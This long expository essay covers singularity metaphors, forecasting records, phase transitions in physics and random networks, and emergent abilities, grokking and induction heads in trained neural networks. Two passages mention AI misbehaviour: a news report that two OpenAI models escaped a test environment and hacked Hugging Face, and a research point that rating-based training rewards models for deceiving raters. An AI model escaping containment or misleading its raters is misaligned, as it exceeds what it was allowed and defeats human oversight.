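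His employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dropped the word from its name in 2013. MIRI (2013), as the institute became, gave a commercial reason rather than rejecting the idea. Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations had agreed on a change of name to avoid brand confusion. Market research then pointed to a general name, because researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". Staff still had positive associations with the old name. One online reader welcomed the change because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

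### Past the event horizon

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, revived the event horizon metaphor in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Fortune (2025) interpreted the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay makes the more modest claim that existing tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

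Physics partly supports his calm tone. According to general relativity, nothing special happens to a person crossing the horizon of a large black hole. Whether gravity tears apart anyone who gets close, as *The event horizon is near* describes, depends on the black hole's mass. Gravity pulls harder on the end of the body nearer the centre, and at the horizon this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the mass. For a black hole of ten solar masses, the difference between the head and feet of a two-metre person is about twenty million times the Earth's gravity. For the one at the centre of our galaxy, it is about one nine-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, far too little to feel.

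Nothing marks an event horizon locally, so a traveller could not tell from the surroundings that they had crossed it. The horizon's position depends on whether light will ever escape, and so on the whole future. An uneventful present is therefore not evidence for Altman's claim that humanity is past the horizon, because the present would also be uneventful outside it.

Someone falling freely from far away into our galaxy's central black hole would take about 28 seconds to get from the horizon to the singularity, and the stretching would exceed ten times the Earth's gravity only in the last tenth of a second. Altman ends by hoping that humanity will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", but the metaphor doesn't fit that hope, because a person falling into a black hole would not survive the singularity. This isn't evidence that AI will end badly. It only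 means that the traveller can't infer what comes next from a quiet crossing of the horizon.

Altman also describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks this way from every point, so it has no horizon to cross. In the 1998 symposium, the futurist Alexander Chislenko proposed a term that fits Altman's meaning better, a "Concept Horizon", whose position depends on the observer and keeps moving, like the horizon at sea, which a ship never gets past.

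In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when Mowshowitz thought that by default it clearly wouldn't be. The image of a gentle crossing makes Altman's case more persuasive, because readers can see that life is still normal and feel reassured.

Altman's later remarks were inconsistent about when the singularity occurs. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he told a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), disagreed with Altman because the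 AI had not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. In December, Sanders reports, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He had thus placed humanity past the horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just before it that December, which shows that the word has no agreed test.

The December interview is nevertheless more useful on prediction. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman said that the order of coming inventions would probably be very unpredictable but that the trend seemed certain. He also wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge thought unpredictability would result from a transition that nobody could prevent, whereas Altman now treats it as something that policy could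 postpone.

### The record of forecasts

Vinge thought people could predict roughly when the singularity would arrive, but not what would follow it. Based on trends in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and he quoted Good's 1965 forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, he also joked about dates, telling an audience that some fans had formed a "2014 Club" and then naming 13 May of that year.

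| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before the century ends | 1965 | Wrong |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open, with four years left |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI around 2029 | 2005 | Open |
| Altman: systems that "figure out novel insights", likely in 2026 | 2025 | Right |
| Altman: robots that do tasks in the real world, possibly in 2027 | 2025 | Open |

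Vinge's forecast spanned 25 years, and AI's present abilities make it look much better than Good's. Whether it proves correct may depend on how one defines greater-than-human intelligence, because AI systems already surpass people at many intellectual tasks but not at others.

In the 1998 replies, Vinge made a less famous but more specific forecast about software. If engineers went on building large systems by conventional, deterministic methods, he would bet against the Singularity, because the systems would become too complex to manage. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, he thought it was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. The biological description is loose, but he identified the right change of method. In 2012, an artificial neural network won the leading image-recognition contest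 by a wide margin, and developers have since trained their strongest AI systems instead of programming their behaviour by hand.

Forecasters have made large errors over much shorter horizons. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, reviews predictions that professional forecasters made in 2021. They expected the best AI score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. They slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its 2022 tournament. Experts had given AI about a 9% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records in other fields had given it about 2%. AI systems reached that standard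 in July 2025.

These forecasters were predicting how systems designed by people would perform on tests written by people, only a few years ahead. They predicted poorly even without a superhuman mind involved, which fits Hanson's fog better than Vinge's wall. But they also underestimated their own uncertainty. They confidently put the chance of an Olympiad gold at 2%, and a planner who relied on that estimate would have prepared for the wrong year.

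## Phase transitions in physics, history and computing

Forecasters usually extend a trend, and phase transitions are the standard example from physics of a trend that does not continue. A *phase transition* is a change in the large-scale state of a system of many parts as a *control quantity*, such as temperature, passes a *critical value*. Physicists describe the state with an *order parameter*. In a magnet this is the magnetisation, which is large when the atoms' magnetic directions line up and zero when they point in all directions. For boiling water, it is density.

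When water boils at ordinary pressure, its density drops abruptly from that of liquid to that of steam. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C without such a jump. Its magnetisation falls more and more steeply as the temperature rises, until it reaches zero. In the simplest theory, iron ten degrees below that temperature still has about 17% of its full magnetisation. As the pressure rises, liquid water and steam become more alike, and above about 218 atmospheres heating turns liquid into steam gradually, with no jump in density.

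Strictly speaking, only a system with infinitely many parts has a sharp transition. The average properties of a finite system are sums of finitely many terms that each vary smoothly with temperature, so they vary smoothly too. A cup of water has about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, so the departure from a sharp transition is too small to measure, but in small systems it matters. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, showed that transitions must exist in certain infinite models of brain tissue but may not exist in the finite versions, though their short-term behaviour can still change qualitatively.

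Some phase transitions have warning signs. As a magnet cools towards its critical temperature, the patches of aligned atoms that form and dissolve in it become larger and last longer. Boiling can start without any such sign. Water in a very smooth cup can pass 100 °C without bubbling, then erupt when somebody drops in a spoon.

### The largest cluster in a random network

A random network shows how a system can have a threshold without a jump. Take a very large number of nodes and link pairs of them at random, so that each node has *c* links on average. Let *S* be the share of all nodes that belong to the largest connected cluster. A node is outside this cluster only if none of its links lead into it. On average cS of them do, and because the links are random, the chance of having none is e^(−cS). That chance must equal 1 − S, so

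S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation, and up to c = 1 it is the only solution. Above c = 1 there is also a positive solution, and that one describes the network.

| Links per node, c | Share in largest cluster, S | Largest cluster among a million nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | a few dozen |
| 1.0 | 0 | roughly 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 176,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 583,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 797,000 |

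When the network crosses the threshold, it changes from a set of fragments to one in which a single cluster contains a fixed share of all the nodes, S, however large the network. This is a change in kind, but S rises without a jump. Just past the threshold, raising the average number of links per node, c, by 0.01 adds about two percentage points to S. The change may also be slow. If the number of links grew by 1% a year, the largest cluster would take about 41 years after the threshold to reach 58% of the nodes.

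This transition can be predicted well before it happens. Below c = 1, a randomly chosen node belongs to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) nodes on average, which is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. The same formula, with k in place of c, gives the neutron count in Fermi's pile, so the analogy between pile and network is formal in Hesse's sense. Plotted against c, the reciprocal of the average cluster size is a straight line that falls to zero at the transition.

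Popular explanations can obscure the difference between thresholds and jumps. SLMath (2025), a mathematics institute, compares the sudden appearance of an infinite cluster to water turning to ice. Both have a threshold, but only freezing has a jump. The University of Alberta's *The Physics of Percolation* uses a closer comparison, a magnet.

Even when a system is known to have a phase transition, whether people see a jump depends on what they measure. Barabási (1995), in *Dynamics of Random Networks*, found that the activity of a random neural network jumps from zero to a definite level when its connectivity reaches a critical value.

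### Henry Adams dates the end of thought

The American historian Henry Adams applied the idea of phases to human progress in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The title comes from a rule by the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. The rule gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary freely while a given number of phases coexist, and it doesn't involve time. For pure water, the number of free conditions is three minus the number of phases. When liquid water and steam coexist, only one condition can vary freely, so choosing the pressure fixes the boiling point.

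Adams admitted that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History", but he treated human thought as a substance that passes through critical points as water does. He replaced pressure with the attraction that draws society forward, and temperature with society's acceleration. He wrote that acceleration had driven society past one of these points between 1500 and 1700, much as heat makes water "explode as steam".

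To get dates, he assumed that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years was followed by a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17 years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come around 2025.

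The arithmetic doesn't work, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but the same period is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years.

| Unit used | Electric phase ends | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 1905 | 1905 |
| Years (Adams) | 1917 | 1921 |
| Decades | 1955 | 1978 |
| Centuries | 2073 | 2205 |

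The rule also sets no final phase. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so further phases would continue forever, each lasting a little over a year. Adams stopped where he did because he could conceive of nothing beyond pure mathematical thought.

Adams offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left it to physicists to assign real values to his variables. But nobody had a way to measure the attraction or volume of thought. Physicists can draw a phase diagram for water because they have boiled and frozen it at many pressures, whereas Adams had only one history to work from, and people still disagree about where its phases begin.

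### New levels of organisation

Later writers kept the idea of a change in kind but did not give dates for it. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, compared the origin of human thought to water reaching its boiling point, and expected human minds to converge on a further stage. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such a step a *metasystem transition*. As Sandberg describes it, several systems combine under a new level of control, which is weak at first, and the systems specialise as the control improves. Single cells became animals in this way, and animals formed societies.

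Francis Heylighen, another cyberneticist, argued that technology speeds up this process. Competition for resources favours doing more with less, and solutions that people leave in a shared environment, such as a library or a computer network, help others find new ones. He predicted that a global "superorganism" of some kind would form relatively soon.

None of this specifies a control quantity or a critical value. Sandberg calls the idea largely qualitative and points out that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. He also asks whether similar circumstances would lead to similar forms of organisation. If they did, people might forecast the outcome from past transitions without knowing when it would happen.

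The phase transition metaphor is appealing because it separates a change in kind from the speed of change. In an exchange apparently from early 2026, a reader told the technology writer Kevin Kelly that phase transitions "aren't about rate of change" but about a shift in the rules of coordination. Kelly agreed that he had conflated the singularity with an intelligence explosion, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now". The correction is useful, although Kelly then compared the transition to a black hole's horizon, where a traveller would notice no change at all.

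### More is different

*More Is Different* (Philip Anderson, 1972) is the best-known argument from physics that large collections of particles have new properties. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He argued that working out the new properties takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws themselves. Even after physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some cold metals lose all electrical resistance, they took 30 years to explain it.

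Anderson's main example is the effect of size on molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. The left-handed and right-handed forms of sugar therefore stay distinct, although the underlying laws are the same for both. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*.

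This series has no critical size. The flips become rarer until they effectively stop, so a difference in degree can become a difference in kind without a threshold. In the phase transitions that Anderson discusses next, a large number of particles makes the change sharp but doesn't usually cause it. For example, a lake boils at the same temperature as a kettle. Anyone who uses his essay to predict what happens when a system grows must therefore show that size controls the change, as it did in Fermi's pile.

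Anderson cautioned that there might be "no useful parallel" between complexity in simple physical systems and in "the truly complex cultural and biological ones".

### Transitions in computers

In his essay *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Danny Hillis considered the hope that the parallel would hold for machines. He wrote that it would be "very convenient" if intelligence arose from connected neurons as boiling and whirlpools arise from water molecules. One could then wire up a large enough network, and it would begin to think at "some critical mass".

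In 1987, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of Xerox PARC used a calculation to predict that large AI systems would change suddenly once their parts were connected densely enough. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, describes their model, in which each process in a computer triggers *z* others on average. If *z* is below 1, a single process leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *z*) processes, the same formula as for the pile. At *z* = 1, this total becomes infinite.

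They applied this to programs that search for a solution by exploring a tree of choices. Suppose each point offers ten branches, one of them correct, and the program has a rule of thumb for discarding wrong ones. If the solution is 100 steps deep and the rule keeps 9% of the wrong branches, their formula gives about 460 points to examine. At 9.9% the number is about 1,700, and at 11% it is nearly 700,000. The change is smooth because the tree is finite, but a programmer who had tested the search only on shallow trees would hardly have noticed a difference between the three rules.

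Huberman and Hogg also studied networks in which active nodes excite their neighbours. Activity could die away, persist near its source or spread through the whole system. Unlimited spread began at an average of one link per node, the threshold for a random network. In simulations with 100 nodes, the transition was gradual rather than sharp, as theory predicts for a small system. Activity also varied more from run to run near the critical point, which gave some warning of the transition.

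The prediction improved on a metaphor because it specified a control quantity and a critical value. It has little bearing on today's AI, because units in modern neural networks typically have hundreds or thousands of connections each. The networks are already well above one link per node, so making them bigger doesn't take them across that threshold. *Intelligence is not Artificial* still recommends the approach for debates about the singularity, on the grounds that raw speed doesn't change what a machine is, just as an exponentially faster car is still a car and not an elephant.

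The physics proved more directly useful for problems with many constraints, such as fitting exams into a timetable. With few constraints, almost any attempt succeeds, and with very many, it is quickly clear that no solution exists. In 1991, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor connected the hard cases in between with the thresholds of random networks. Selman (1995), in *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions*, reported that these cases arise at a critical ratio of constraints to variables. Researchers could test this by generating thousands of problems on either side of the ratio, but they cannot run a similar experiment on civilisations.

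### Transitions in learning

Physicists applied the mathematics of magnets to neural networks. In the late 1980s, Sompolinsky explained in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* that the units in these networks are usually two-state devices that switch when their input passes a threshold. Simple models of magnets also consist of many interacting two-state parts, so much of the theory carried over.

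Around 1990 these methods gave exact predictions about learning. Géza Györgyi, and separately Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, studied a perceptron whose adjustable weights can only be +1 or −1, and which learns from examples that another perceptron of the same kind has labelled. As the number of examples rises, its error rate on new cases falls gradually from 50% to about 25%. In an infinitely large perceptron, the error then drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight, because only the correct rule still fits every example.

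The jump here is a mathematical result, not a metaphor, and theory gives its position to three decimal places. The earlier part of the error curve gives no sign of it. But a small change in the set-up removes the jump. If the weights can take any value, the error declines smoothly and never reaches zero with finitely many examples per weight. A practical learning program may also miss the jump by getting stuck with a poor rule past the critical point, much as water can stay liquid when heated above its boiling point.

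### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt brought Anderson's essay into the debate about AI risk in January 2022. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), he argued that larger AI systems would differ in kind from existing ones. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale. He used "phase transition" only for sharp changes, such as the nuclear reaction that starts when a lump of uranium grows large enough, and not for gradual ones, such as the division of labour in a growing population.

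Steinhardt listed four such changes in AI. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data in the 1990s, and faster computers made deep neural networks practical around 2015. The third change, in 2020, was the ability of large language models to pick up a task from a few examples. The fourth, in 2021, was "grokking", in which a network learns to handle new cases long after it has memorised its training data. He concluded that extrapolating trends undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends are breaking more often.

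If he is right, some important failures will not be present in any existing system and may appear too quickly for a wait-and-see approach to work, as *More Is Different for AI*, his summary of the series, warns. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) gives deception as an example. Training on human ratings increases a model's reward for misleading the raters, and a more capable model can do so more easily.

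Steinhardt's list had only four cases, and he acknowledged that recency and selection had probably affected it. He still offered to bet on more transitions. In *Appendix More Is Different in Other Domains* he looked to other sciences for a prior, an expectation to hold before seeing the AI evidence. He found that emergence was very common, especially in biology, which he considered most like machine learning. This comparison changed his views about as much as the AI examples did.

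So the analogy was serving as evidence, but weaker evidence than the number of examples suggests. Scientists write about the cases in which growth produces qualitatively new behavior, and seldom about the many in which it doesn't. A list drawn from their work can show that emergence is possible in many kinds of system, but not how often growth produces it. The examples also differ in which quantity drives the change, and some have no threshold.

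The argument spread widely anyway. *Let's Talk About Emergence* traces how writers on AI safety used the unpredictability of emergence to call for more research. It notes that an influential paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cited two studies as evidence of this unpredictability, though neither had described its own findings that way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) asks for stronger evidence of emergence than new abilities, such as signs that a model has developed more compact internal descriptions that help it solve many kinds of problem. This standard is closer to the one in physics, where magnetisation summarises the behaviour of countless atoms in one number.

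Talk of phase transitions encourages people to expect a threshold in AI progress and a change in kind beyond it, and to discount what they learn from small systems. The last effect has the largest consequences for safety research, which often relies on small models. In a random network of 100 nodes, the largest cluster already contains roughly a fifth of them when each node has one link on average (c = 1), and its share rises so gradually with c that an observer might see no threshold. Steinhardt nevertheless thought that well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones, even across transitions.

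Evidence from physics supports him on this. Physicists routinely find critical values by simulating small systems of several sizes and measuring how the transition sharpens as the systems grow. In a random network, a thousandfold increase in nodes makes the blurred range of c about ten times narrower, so results for a few small networks are enough to locate the threshold in a huge one. AI developers also train models in a range of sizes, but to use them in the same way, they would have to know which measurement corresponds to S, and a test score may not.

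## Sudden gains in trained neural networks

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, and its *loss* measures how poor the predictions are. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. As developers use bigger models, more text and more computing power, the average loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Scores on particular tasks can instead stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

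Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at a size of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Then the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much computation.

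Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition, citing Huberman and Hogg's 1987 work. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, credits them with making the physics metaphor "concrete and rigorous", which seems too generous. They did not identify a critical value that holds across model families, and they expected better training data to lower the scale at which an ability appears. They also made unpredictability part of the definition, although physicists can predict many phase transitions very well. They use "phase transition" in the loose sense of any large change that looks sharp on a graph.

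### The scoring dispute

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that harsh scoring produces many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
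|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model improves steadily in the first two columns, but the score in the last column is almost zero until quite late. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right has about a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero, which makes it look unable to do the task at all.

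Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They tested only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so any change between those two sizes would look like a single step.

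Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those rules. Stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team rescored the same outputs by the probability the model gave each option.

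Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent capabilities. His paper is more careful and says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

One reply is that the harsh score may be the one that matters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that success is all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings. A password with one wrong character fails, and an attack program that is 90% correct may not run. In such cases the jump in consequences is real even if the skill behind it grew smoothly. But anyone who measured the smooth quantity could predict the jump. So the scoring argument weakens the claim that these abilities are unpredictable more than the claim that their effects arrive suddenly.

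Another reply is that some jumps remain when the scoring gives partial credit. Snell and colleagues found one on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, when they measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer.

### Abilities and training loss

Model size is a poor control quantity for a phase transition, because a small model trained on a lot of good text can outperform a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, whatever their size.

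On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Accuracy on MMLU, for example, stayed near the 25% that guessing gives and then began to climb. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous scores.

This is a threshold without a jump, like the one in a random network. Snell and colleagues describe it with a simple equation. If *L* is the loss and *E* the loss at which the ability appears, then

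score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope afterwards. The line bends at *E* but does not break.

A loss of 2.2 depends on the text used to measure it, so it isn't a constant of nature like the boiling point of water. The relation between loss and ability can also change with the training text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that the relation holds across different architectures as long as the training data stay the same. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in toy models, where most sizes made the same jump at about the same loss. Loss results from training, so developers can't set it directly. Knowing that abilities depend on loss also isn't enough to predict the loss at which a new ability will appear.

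Many tasks have no such predictable relation to loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Some of the other 28 showed sudden breakthroughs, but on others the scores were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as models grew. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one study and a regular one in another that changed details such as the number of answer choices.

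A few thresholds follow from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. It is a good counterexample only to the claim that all emergence comes from scoring. Since the task was designed to need many layers, it gives little evidence of how often ordinary abilities require a minimum number of them.

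### Luck between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can end differently because a random *seed* determines the network's starting weights and the order of its examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed that this variation can create apparent jumps. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size.

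At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. The groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so harsh scoring did not cause the split.

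Suppose that training runs at five successive model sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of success, and that someone trains one model at each size. There is a 57% chance that the results will show a single clean jump from failure to success, even though the underlying chance rose steadily. There is a 41% chance that at least one larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Developers seldom train their largest models more than once because it costs too much, so they can't tell from the graph whether the underlying chance jumped or rose steadily.

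Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An *attention head* is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Such runs became typical only in larger networks, so someone who trained one network at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

They also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5, in 80 runs that each gave its final layers new random weights and then continued its training. When a tenth of the extra training data came from MMLU, the runs with the 500-million-parameter version split into two groups by score, while those with the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around chance or better. This is weaker evidence about general abilities, because the failed runs had mostly not learned to give answers in the multiple-choice format and all 80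 runs shared most of their earlier training.

### Grokking

A network can also change suddenly during a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again at zero after 96, like the hours on a clock. They trained the network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest.

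The network memorised the training problems and answered them almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the unseen problems, it improved very little before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This is the grokking that Steinhardt counted among his four changes. The improvement looks most sudden on a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, the rise from the first real signs of improvement to near-perfect accuracy takes up about nine tenths of the run.

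The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, when the network learned from 25–30% of the problems, cutting that share by one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the network improved on seen and unseen problems at the same time.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. Their network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible problems, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at five frequencies, each going round the circle at a different speed, and combines the results. The network did no better than chance when they removed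 those frequencies from its calculations, and slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

This gave them two ways to track hidden progress. They measured the loss with only the five important frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump in test accuracy. The network first memorised the training problems, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training procedure penalises large weights. Test accuracy rose sharply in this last stage, after the network had learned the general method.

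Here a smooth process produced the jump, as in the ten-token example, though the cause was different. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had trained the network and understood its solution. Somebody watching a new network learn an unknown method would not know which frequencies to track. Their account also may not cover every case. They found no grokking without a penalty on large weights or a similar constraint, whereas Power and colleagues' million-step run had no such penalty.

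Grokking also occurs outside neural networks, and researchers can induce or prevent it on some tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it for arithmetic. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposed designing networks so that they can't easily memorise, with the aim of avoiding the delay before they generalise.

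### Transitions derived from mathematics

For some idealised learners, theorists have derived a phase transition in the strict sense. The perceptron whose error drops to zero at 1.245 examples per weight is one. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general route. (The name refers to points where different weights produce the same behaviour, and has nothing to do with a technological singularity.)

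The theory describes an ideal learner that considers all possible weights at once and favours those that best explain the data. For a group of similar solutions, the quantity to minimise is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n,

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The second term acts as a charge for complexity. It grows much more slowly than the first, so a simple but inaccurate solution can win at first and lose later.

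Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 10 higher. They are equally probable when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. Because probabilities depend exponentially on F, the complex solution's probability rises quickly, from about 0.4% after 8,500 examples to 99.5% after 9,700, although neither solution has changed. This resembles water freezing, in that two distinct states exist and the favoured one switches.

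Real training changes one set of weights step by step and can get stuck on a solution that the ideal learner would have abandoned. Researchers have nevertheless used a local version of λ to identify stages in real training runs. Howe (2026) notes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that this work detected the stages after the fact.

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel applied related methods to grokking in two-layer networks. They derived a first-order, or abrupt, transition, after which some of the network's units have specialised in the rule while others have changed little, much as ice and water can coexist in a glass. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also analyses two-layer networks and tries to explain the whole sequence from memorising to generalising.

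The first-order account suggests a reason for the long delay in grokking. A network might keep giving memorised answers after a better solution has become available, much as superheated water stays liquid above its boiling point. This doesn't fit easily with the smooth hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found, since superheated water doesn't gradually turn to steam before it erupts. Grokking may well happen differently in different set-ups.

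No one has produced a comparable derivation for large language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) sensibly looks for abrupt changes in continuous measures of a model's internal state, which avoids the scoring problem. To establish a phase transition in the strict sense, though, researchers would also need to show that the change becomes sharper as networks grow and converges on a definite critical value.

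### Induction heads

The best-studied sudden change in language models happens early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced it to a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. If the text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the mechanism makes "Potter" more likely to follow. It needs two attention heads in different layers. One records which token came before each token, and the other, the *induction head*, uses this to find the token that followed the earlier "Harry" and copy it.

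Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. Removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, so other mechanisms may contribute.

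The gain may be sudden partly because half of this mechanism is of little use without the other half. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network that had to pick the correct label from two shown earlier. For a while it chose between them at random. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

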